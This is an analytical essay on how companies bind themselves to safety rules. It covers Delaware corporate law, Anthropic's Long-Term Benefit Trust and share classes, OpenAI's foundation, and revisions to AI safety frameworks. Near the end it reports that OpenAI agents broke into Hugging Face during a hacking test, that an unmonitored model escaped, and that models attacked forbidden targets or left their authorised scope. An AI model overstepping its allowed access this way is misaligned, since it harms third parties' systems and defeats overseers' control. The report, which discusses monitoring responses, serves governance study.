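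Few people can sue over the balance. Under section 367, stockholders can do so only if they together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. In an unlisted company worth $100 billion, the plaintiffs would need $2 billion of stock. The public that the company is supposed to benefit cannot sue on this ground, because under the statute its interest in the company's purpose does not create a duty for directors to it.

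A Delaware public benefit corporation states its public benefit purpose in its charter, so the directors cannot remove it alone. Until 2020, removing it required approval from two-thirds of the voting shares. Delaware then abolished that requirement, and the board and a simple majority of the voting shares can now turn the company into an ordinary corporation unless the charter requires a larger vote.

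### The seven-member board in court

Suppose stockholders replace four of the seven directors, and the new majority wants to release the hazardous product without the safeguard. If the rule is only a resolution, the new directors can repeal it and no court will stop them. The company may have a claim against a chief executive who ships the product before the repeal, but the new majority normally decides whether the company sues.

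A bylaw requiring six votes to release such a product has a better chance of being enforced, because it regulates how the board decides and leaves the decision to the directors. A stockholder could ask the Court of Chancery to enforce it, and the court probably would, although it might hesitate if the old directors had adopted the bylaw just before an election they expected to lose. The four new directors could repeal the bylaw if the charter lets the board amend bylaws and repeal doesn't also require six votes. A majority of the stockholders could ordinarily repeal it in any case. If the bylaw banned the release outright, a court would probably refuse to enforce it, for the reason Jacobs gave in *CA*.

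A charter provision comes closest to what the old board wanted. It may ban the release outright, since section 141(a) makes an exception for charters, and the new directors and the stockholders can remove it only by acting together. Under section 124 of the Delaware Code, any stockholder or the state's attorney general may ask a court to stop the company from doing something its charter gives it no power to do. But the same section provides that an act is not invalid just because the company lacked the power to do it, so a stockholder who sues after the product has shipped is probably too late to undo the sale. The section's list of people who may raise the lack of power does not include a hospital that bought the product or a patient it injured.

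The provision also depends on who owns the company. A founder who holds most of the votes can elect directors who will propose the amendment and then pass it himself. In a very small company, the stockholders may prefer to take the decision from the board. Delaware allows this for a *close corporation*, which has few stockholders and does not sell shares to the public. Under the Delaware Code's *Agreements restricting discretion of directors* (2023), stockholders who do this also take on the directors' liability for the decision.

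The old board could instead have used section 122(18) without a stockholder vote. It might have sold one share to a charitable foundation and promised that the company would never release the product without the safeguard. That promise would still bind the company under the next board, and the foundation could sue if the company broke it. The foundation would want the contract to provide for a court order stopping the release, because the owner of a single share loses almost no money when a dangerous product goes on sale and so could recover little in damages. The foundation's trustees could also release the company from the promise whenever they chose, perhaps after a large donation.

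## Giving someone outside the board the power to refuse a change

A foundation with one share and a contract can hold the board to its promise even if all seven directors want to break it. This is the standard reply to the release argument, which fails once the board gives someone else the power to release it from the promise.

A company can give an outsider the power to refuse a change in two ways. It can make a binding promise to the outsider, who may sue if the company breaks it. Or it can make the outsider's consent a condition of any valid change, as Hart's imaginary Parliament did for the Engineers' Union. Only the second way removes the board's power to make the change without consent, so it is clearly safer when a product could do harm that damages cannot repair.

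### Five kinds of outside holder

How much protection the rule gets depends on what the outsider can refuse, who can go to court if the company ignores the refusal, and who can remove the outsider.

| Holder | What it can refuse | Who can sue | Who can remove the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract partner | Whatever the contract covers | The partner | Usually nobody, but the contract may expire |
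| Owner of a special share | The actions listed in the charter | The owner of the share | Usually nobody without the owner's consent |
| Purpose trust | Whatever its shares allow, often only the choice of directors | The people named in the trust agreement | Whoever the trust agreement names, often the other trustees |
| Controlling charity | Whatever its votes allow | The state's attorney general and the charity's own directors | The charity's board, or a court |
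| Public official | Whatever a law or a settlement allows | The official | Voters, or a superior |

Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, shows how much the last column matters. When Unilever bought it in 2000, they agreed that an independent board would keep authority over Ben & Jerry's social mission. In December 2025 Ben & Jerry's new parent, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, limited board members to nine years of service, which forced out the chair, Anuradha Mittal, after a long dispute. The independent board still existed, but the company it was supposed to restrain had changed who could sit on it.

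The owner of a special share is harder to remove. Delaware law gives a class of shares its own vote on any charter amendment that would adversely change its powers, so the owner of a class with only one share can block an amendment abolishing it. The charter also has to give the class a vote on mergers, since Delaware courts have allowed companies to cancel a class of shares through a merger when the charter gave that class a vote only on amendments.

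The United States government acquired such a share in U.S. Steel in June 2025, as a condition of letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy the firm. The share lets the president veto some plant closures, among other things. That September, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but dropped the plan after the government indicated it would use the share.

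A charity that controls a company can change its own mind, so someone else has to be able to restrain it. The trust that funds a school in Hershey, Pennsylvania, held about 77 per cent of the votes in the Hershey chocolate company, and in 2002 its trustees decided to sell. The state's attorney general, who supervises charities, persuaded a court to halt the sale, and the trustees turned down an offer of $12.5 billion. An official with the power to refuse a change may have his own reasons for using it. The attorney general was running for governor at the time, and the sale was deeply unpopular in the town. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated in 2008 that his intervention cost the company's shareholders about $2.7 billion.

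### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The company had created a special class of stock, Class T, for the trust alone to hold, and this stock lets the trust elect and remove some of the company's directors. The number was to grow as time passed and the company raised money, reaching a majority of the board within four years. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first five for one-year terms, and the trustees elect their own successors.

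A purpose trust serves an aim instead of a named beneficiary. This one shares the company's aim, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Humanity cannot sue trustees who neglect that aim. The trust agreement lets the company enforce its terms, along with groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Those who can enforce the terms are therefore largely the people whose interests the trustees are supposed to balance against everyone else's.

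Anthropic wanted the trust to be hard to undo but doubted that it had got the design right the first time. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes three ways to amend it. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could do the same until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough majority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees.

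Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe". The required majority would rise as the trust gained power, because by then the company would have more experience and the stakes would be higher. The announcement gave no figures. Fortune (2026) later called the investors' power a "kill switch".

The failsafe is awkward because the trustees are most useful when they refuse something stockholders want. But without it, five people who choose their own successors would control most of a very powerful company's board, and nobody could correct the design if it turned out badly. A rising threshold is a reasonable compromise. Its strength depends heavily on who holds the votes, since a large majority is hard to assemble from thousands of scattered investors and much easier if one group already holds half.

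### The 2026 share structure

Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares on 26 October 2026 and amended the filing on 2 November. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the offering raised a record $81.3 billion.

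Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, at one vote a share |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires |
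| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, with one share | The election and removal of a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders, with one share | General matters, with 50.1 per cent of the votes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

The founders' share was a late addition. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares the seven drafts of the filing and finds no such share in the first draft, which left control with the trust. The trust kept its seats in later drafts, but the founders gained a majority of the vote on nearly everything else stockholders decide.

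Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to cast the Class F share, so any four can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If no majority can agree, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A holders. New Class A shares do not dilute the 50.1 per cent, and the founders would keep it even if they gave away most of their own stock, as they have pledged to do.

The board has seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists who held them on 7 October, before the listing. Common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Holders of preferred stock, mostly outside investors, had elected Yasmin Razavi. The other four seats belonged to the trust. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held three of them, and the fourth had been empty since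 Jay Kreps resigned in May.

The empty seat left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by the stockholders, and the charter let the chief executive break a tie. The trust was entitled to a majority of the board but did not have one, because its trustees had not yet replaced Kreps. The trust still fills four seats now that the company is listed, and the founders' share normally decides who fills the other three.

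According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the founders' share ends once their joint company has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus, adds that a further 450 days must then pass before Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it. Class A holders would then elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose.

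Class T has no expiry date, so the trust would keep its four seats. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, the board would also divide into three groups serving three-year terms. Stockholders would therefore need longer to replace the directors they elect. If Class T were eliminated, or passed to someone with no commitment to the company's mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, but that purpose alone would do little to protect a costly safeguard.

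### Who can overrule the trust

The founders' 50.1 per cent does not by itself give them a say over the trust's directors, because Class F has no vote on those seats. The charter in force before the listing also protected the trust's share. Loops found that the company could convert Class T into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, reached a similar reading of an earlier version of the charter, though its author thought that reading "seems crazy".

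Loops inferred that any power to dismantle the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. That fits the 2023 design, in which stockholders could change "the Trust and its powers". A majority large enough to rewrite the trust agreement would not need to change the stock. It could perhaps change how trustees take office, and the new trustees could then vote the same Class T share differently.

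Whether the founders can assemble that majority is disputed. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This is plausible, since the employees' Class E shares must exist to vote on something, but unconfirmed. The prospectus cover describes Class E as voting "only on certain limited matters", which neither supports nor refutes the claim. According to Libnanews, changes to the Class T arrangements have their own conditions, so a bare majority on general matters may well not be enough.

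How easily the founders could change the trust depends heavily on the exact threshold. If, for illustration, a change took two-thirds of all votes and the founders' share counted for its usual 50.1 per cent, they would need only a third of the remaining votes. If it took 85 per cent, they would need 70 per cent of the rest. Some of those votes would come from their own Class A stock. According to the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven founders own about 1.7 billion shares between them, including some options.

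If Mowshowitz is right, the trust is a weaker check than it looked in 2023. Outside investors would have had to organise to overrule it then, whereas now the company's leaders and employees could do so. They would still have to act together, and employees who joined because of the company's mission might refuse. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic allots Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the stock employees have pledged to charity. This gives more votes to employees who want their money to do good, although their charities also receive more if the share price rises.

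He adds that Class E ends when the founders' share does. Founders and employees could then no longer use those shares to overrule the trust, and the trustees would matter much more. Mowshowitz doubts that they are the right people to protect safety in particular. The first five included Paul Christiano, who had founded a research centre on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. By October 2026 the four trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke.

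### Choosing directors and controlling the safety policy

Even a trust that nobody could overrule would not control Anthropic's safety policy. The trust can choose directors but has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. The 2023 design gave them advance notice of certain major actions, which according to loops included transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Notice lets the trustees object to an action but not veto it.

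Suppose Anthropic's board approved a weaker safeguard by five votes to two and the trustees disapproved. The trustees could ask the directors to reconsider. If that failed, they could remove the four directors they had elected, find replacements and wait for the new board to meet. The replacements could not simply follow the trustees' instructions, because they would owe duties to the company and its stockholders. This might take weeks, and if the company released a model in the meantime, the change of board would come too late to affect that release.

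The threat of removal may work better than removal, since directors who expect to lose their seats have reason to consult the trustees first. The board also has a safety and risk committee. When the company filed its prospectus, the committee's members were Narasimhan and Liddell, who both held seats filled by the trust. But the committee answers to the board, so the protection it offers also depends on whom the trustees choose.

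### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the outside holder is a charity with a more direct power. It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. OpenAI began as that charity in 2015 and later set up a business under the charity's control. In October 2025, after long negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it turned the business into a public benefit corporation. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the sole power to appoint directors and received about 26 per cent of the company.

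The attorneys general obtained several commitments in return for not opposing the change. When deciding safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

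The committee can therefore stop an individual release without replacing anybody, which Anthropic's trustees cannot do. But it belongs to a foundation that was hardly separate from the company. When the restructuring took effect, all the foundation's directors, including the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board, except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. The undertakings required only that, within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including Kolter, not sit on the company's board. When the same people sit on both boards, the company is close to giving consent to itself, and the release argument applies again.

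Formal power over directors and executives is also hard to use. In November 2023, before the restructuring, the charity's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The board still had the formal power to dismiss him, but OpenAI would have lost most of its staff if the board had stood by its decision.

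The attorneys general are outside both boards and can go to court, so they are better placed than the foundation to refuse a change, but they can also agree to one. A critic interviewed by Fortune said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the October 2025 agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. If they agreed, OpenAI would be properly released from its undertakings by officials who answer to voters in two states, and people elsewhere who had relied on those undertakings would have no say.

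Private enforcement is more difficult. The attorney general normally sues when a charity departs from its purpose, and donors usually cannot, since a completed gift is no longer theirs. Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, argued in *Musk v. OpenAI* that he had given the money on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a charity. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the main claims go to trial. She rejected the argument that Musk could not sue because he had made much of his donation through intermediaries.

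That ruling helps large donors more than anyone else. It accepted that a person who gives money for a particular purpose may ask a court to protect that purpose, but it did not find that OpenAI had made Musk a binding promise or broken one. An ordinary user who had read and believed OpenAI's founding statements would have had no gift to sue over. Musk also runs a competing AI company, so he has his own reasons to enforce the alleged promise or to settle.

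### The regress objection

A sceptic can apply the release argument to the outsider's veto too. The board grants the veto in a document that somebody can amend. If the board can amend it alone, the veto is worth little. If a second outsider has to agree, somebody can amend that outsider's powers too, and adding a third leaves the same problem. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* makes this objection to Anthropic's trust. It argues that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, so Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

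A restraint can bind the board even though, as the sceptic rightly says, somebody can always undo it. Even a veto in a Delaware charter depends on a statute, which the legislature can rewrite, as it did after the *Moelis* ruling. But the board may be unable to undo the restraint, and the people who can may not want to. The seven directors remain bound if only legislators with no interest in their product can release them.

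Dividing the power to refuse among several outside parties can block more reckless changes while still letting most sensible ones through. Suppose each party would accept a reckless change half the time and a sensible one nine times out of ten. With a single party, those are the odds that a change passes. If three parties must all agree and they decide independently, a reckless change passes one time in eight and a sensible one nearly three times in four.

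The calculation depends on the three parties deciding independently. If they all want the same things, the second and third add almost no protection. Anthropic's founders and employees both own a great deal of its stock and work in the same building, so they are less independent of each other than either group is of the trustees, who have no financial stake. OpenAI's foundation owns about a quarter of the company it controls, so it has more to give away when the company's value rises. The attorneys general own no shares, but they may care about keeping a large employer in their state.

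Dividing the power also doesn't help if one of the parties can change the powers of the others. If changing a rule requires the consent of the board, the stockholders and a trust, but the stockholders can rewrite the trust on their own, the change needs only two agreements. A founder group with half the votes may need little help to get either. Using Anthropic's failsafe therefore has to be harder than persuading the trustees, or people who want a change will go around them.

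## How AI developers have changed their own safety policies

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which it described as "a living document", and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three companies have since rewritten parts of these policies, and Anthropic alone had issued eight new versions by July 2026. These revisions provide a record of how boards and executives use their power to amend rules once the rules become burdensome.

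### Who can change the policies

Anthropic has the most specific amendment clause of the three. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, propose changes. The board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT", the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can object to a change but cannot block it. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences, so outsiders may not learn of an amendment until it is in force.

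The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". A lenient interpretation can loosen a requirement without an amendment, and so without a board vote or an entry in the published record of changes.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives executives more of the power. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff, recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a safety committee of the board oversees these decisions. Changes to the framework go through the same steps. The directors can reverse a change, but the executives do not need their approval before making it.

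Google DeepMind's framework is looser still. In its February 2025 version, internal councils approve the company's response when a model reaches a dangerous capability, but there is no set procedure for changing the framework.

| Framework | Who approves changes | Who is consulted | Notice | Can a rival's conduct justify loosening? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The board | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Publication by the day of effect | Yes, the main promises to delay depend on what rivals do |
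| OpenAI, April 2025 | Leadership, which the board can overrule | The Safety Advisory Group | None set | Yes, on conditions |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | None set | Yes, adopting the safeguards may depend on whether others do |

According to *OpenAI sharpens focus on safety with updated Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and it must keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The last condition is weaker than it sounds, because it ties OpenAI's minimum to the safeguards of its least careful competitor.

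These clauses have a reasonable purpose, since a company that holds back alone may lose customers and researchers without making anyone safer. But if each developer may loosen its rules when another does, one reckless release could allow them all to do so. Each company also judges for itself whether the condition holds. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell and will have to use its best judgement.

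### The revision record

| Date | Change | Tighter or looser | Who approved | Was the old clause about to apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0: promise to pause if safeguards fall behind | New rule | Board | No earlier clause |
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0: tests every six months instead of three; new threshold for AI research | Mixed | Board | Yes, Anthropic had just missed a deadline |
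| February 2025 | Google drops its pledge not to build AI for weapons | Looser | Not announced | Unclear |
| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1: new thresholds; drops promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed | Board | Yes, a model needing the next level came in May |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's second version: drops persuasion, adds AI self-improvement and the clause on rivals | Mixed | Presumably leadership | For biology, soon; for persuasion, no |
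| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2: excludes more insiders from its security standard | Looser | Board | Yes, eight days later |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds a threshold for harmful manipulation | Tighter | Not announced | No |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0: drops the unilateral promise to pause; adds public risk reports | Looser on pausing, tighter on disclosure | Board | It was getting closer |
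| April–May 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 to 3.3: trustees gain powers over outside reviews; two thresholds redefined | Mixed | Board | Unclear |
| July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4: narrower threshold for automated research; fewer staff see full risk reports; must disclose redactions | Mixed | Board | Unclear |
| August 2026 | OpenAI announces that it will revise its framework, without giving a date | Tighter in practice | Not announced | Yes, for the most dangerous cyber capabilities |

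Anthropic's October 2024 revision followed breaches of the original policy. Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls from the first year in its public log of revisions. For example, the company finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline and, in others, omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The new version allowed six months between rounds because the company thought the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. Anthropic treated the late tests as a breach of the rule then in force and amended the rule afterwards, whereas Bork's defenders had claimed that firing Cox was itself an amendment.

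The May 2025 revision is harder to defend. Anthropic was about to apply its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, a set of stronger protections, for the first time. The security part was meant to prevent model theft, but it already excluded theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. On 14 May Anthropic excluded theft by all sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people getting weapons advice from an unguarded model, and that these people were more likely to get it by tricking the model than through theft by one of a few employees. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic both made it and accepted it, eight days before it would have had to meet the stricter standard.

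OpenAI described its April 2025 revision in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. The company stopped tracking persuasion, the danger that a model could change people's beliefs on a large scale. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue, or deal with it in its usage rules. OpenAI had rated its recent models a medium risk for persuasion, which did not block their release, so dropping the category probably did not remove an immediate constraint. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a similar danger to its framework.

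Some amendments redefine what triggers a rule. In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed its threshold for models that automate AI research. A model does not cross it if overall progress stays steady, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic reasons that steady progress is little evidence of runaway acceleration. But the same threshold determines when Anthropic's strongest promises to delay apply and when some risk reports need outside review, so the change also postpones those duties.

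When AI developers loosened a rule, it was usually close to applying. This timing fits two explanations. A company may drop a rule because compliance has become burdensome, or it may discover that the rule is badly written only when it prepares to follow it. An independent opinion on each change would help distinguish them. Anthropic's trustees could give one, but the policy does not require the company to publish their advice.

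### Anthropic's version 3.0

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a rule much like the seven-member board's resolution. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. The promise did not depend on what other developers did.

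Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed the company's earlier commitment to pause AI development if its safety measures fell behind. The company argued that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. It said that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

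Anthropic's remaining promises to delay are in an appendix. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers the situation that worried Anthropic most, a close race against developers with weak safeguards.

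Anthropic added other duties in exchange. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it calls public but "not hard commitments", and grades itself on them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed one goal in October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 target, by building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their dangers.

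The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve these reports. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report. But the board can amend the policy after merely consulting the trust, so the directors could remove the trust's veto and then approve the report themselves. This is another two-step repeal, although the trustees could respond by replacing the directors they elect.

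The old promise had not yet forced Anthropic to stop work on a model. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating the work of junior AI researchers, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing that threshold would have required a written case on the dangers of a misaligned model, not an automatic pause. The policy also had more demanding thresholds. In version 3.0, the company acknowledged that the situation in which it would have to pause alone "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

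Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, defended it in a personal post the day it came out. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might lower its requirements if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was tying itself to the mast, and that the company was responsible for that impression. He also argued that a company that writes unilateral requirements years in advance has to guess which protections will matter, and may later spend effort satisfying the text when other work would reduce more risk.

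Anthropic's experience gives this second argument some support. By Anthropic's account, the three-month testing deadline led to hurried tests, and the company came to regard fixed lists of security controls as too rigid. These are reasons to rewrite the deadlines and lists, but they do not show that the central promise had worked badly, since it had never stopped Anthropic from doing anything useful. The case against that promise rests on a prediction about what rivals would do during a pause.

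In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz charged that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic's chief executive provides some evidence for this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the firms they turned down why. He does not mention the promise to pause, but it was among the best-known of those practices. GovAI notes that such frameworks have also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so legislators may have relied on them too.

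Karnofsky's first argument shows that Anthropic was bound by its old rule until it repealed the rule, and that it followed its own procedure in doing so. The argument does not show whether Anthropic also owed the promise to anyone. Tenants whose lease lets the landlord change the house rules would expect occasional changes to laundry hours, but they would not expect him to use that clause to turn off the heating. Similarly, a reader of a "living document" could expect new tests and thresholds without expecting Anthropic to drop the central promise.

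The older versions did warn that Anthropic might make one exception, lowering its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. But by its own account, that situation had not arisen when it withdrew the promise. The critics therefore seem right that Anthropic disappointed expectations it had encouraged. In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) correctly called the policy a "voluntary framework", but most promises are voluntary, so this does not seem to answer the criticism.

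Nobody who relied on the promise had a contract to enforce, and the prospect of losing trust did not deter Anthropic from making the change. It is hard to know how much the change hurt the company, but any commercial damage was probably small, since investors valued it at up to $2 trillion when it listed its shares nine months later.

### The ASL-3 safeguards

The old policy did restrain Anthropic at least once. On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 protections, which included stronger security and filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that its model was dangerous enough to need these protections, as it had been able to for earlier models, though it had not established that the model was that dangerous.

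Under the October 2024 version of the policy, Anthropic had to upgrade its safeguards unless it could make a positive case that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold. The company still judged how strong the evidence was, but the rule determined what it had to do when it was uncertain.

The rule also made Anthropic prepare. When Anthropic adopted that version, it published plans for the protections it would need, including filters that check a model's answers as it writes them. It had about seven months to build them before Claude Opus 4 came out. Anthropic later described this kind of pressure, which it calls a forcing function, as one of the policy's successes. It might have built the filters anyway, but knowing that a release depended on them gave its engineers a reason to finish on time.

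The insider amendment makes this a less clear example of self-binding, because Anthropic kept the rule that linked the model to the standard but changed part of the standard a week before it applied. Anthropic does seem to have kept its commitment on the filters.

### OpenAI's pauses and the release of GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then stopped some of its models from running code or using tools in its research systems. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the models it was preparing for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes these steps and adds that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold.

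OpenAI relied mostly on new judgement, rather than its existing rules, when it responded to the Hugging Face breach. It wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". OpenAI had also missed the danger under its existing rules. It had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company now requires monitoring for all tool-using training and tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it was then selling. This monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

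The framework played a larger part in a second set of pauses. It has two danger levels, High and Critical. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused only the work on Astra that did not meet new security controls.

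At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". The halt was a placeholder for rules that OpenAI would write later. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the April 2025 version, observed that the company had not yet worked out what to do about Critical capabilities.

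OpenAI never halted all development of Astra. By 18 August, some of the model's training and testing was running under the new controls, while much of the rest remained paused. Whether this complied with the framework depends partly on when its requirement to halt applied. OpenAI formally declared Astra Critical only on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and by then it considered the safeguards ready. If the requirement also covered models that might be Critical, the halt should have begun on 7 August.

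The other concerns how OpenAI could end a halt. Read literally, the framework lets the company resume once it has specified adequate standards, so a halt need last only as long as it takes to write them. The framework separately requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, both during development and before release. On this reading, OpenAI could resume work as soon as it had controls it judged good enough, which is roughly what it did.

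OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The framework allowed the release of a Critical model if the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, and OpenAI concluded that they did. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited hacking requests that used tricks to get round its training, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol with its production safeguards off went after forbidden targets in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra did so in none.

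These are large improvements, but the framework sets no figure that a model has to reach. The forum post argued in 2025 that the framework was not much of a commitment because it left the level of assurance open. OpenAI's first version was more definite, allowing the company to release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to claim that its safeguards brought Astra down from the top of a four-level scale to medium. It might have made that claim, but outsiders could have tested it more easily than one that depends on the word "sufficiently".

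The standing rule still had an effect. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* notes that Astra was the first model to trigger the tougher safeguards. The framework gave OpenAI's staff a label and a reason to delay, while executives decided how long the delay lasted and what would end it. They also limited Astra's strongest hacking features to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI knew this would hinder some legitimate defensive work.

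OpenAI next shelved an entire model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It did so after internal tests in which, according to the Wall Street Journal, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, cites this as a case where the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. It also describes new procedures, including a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. OpenAI had adopted some of the safety standards since July, so the decision looks like discretion that was starting to become rules.

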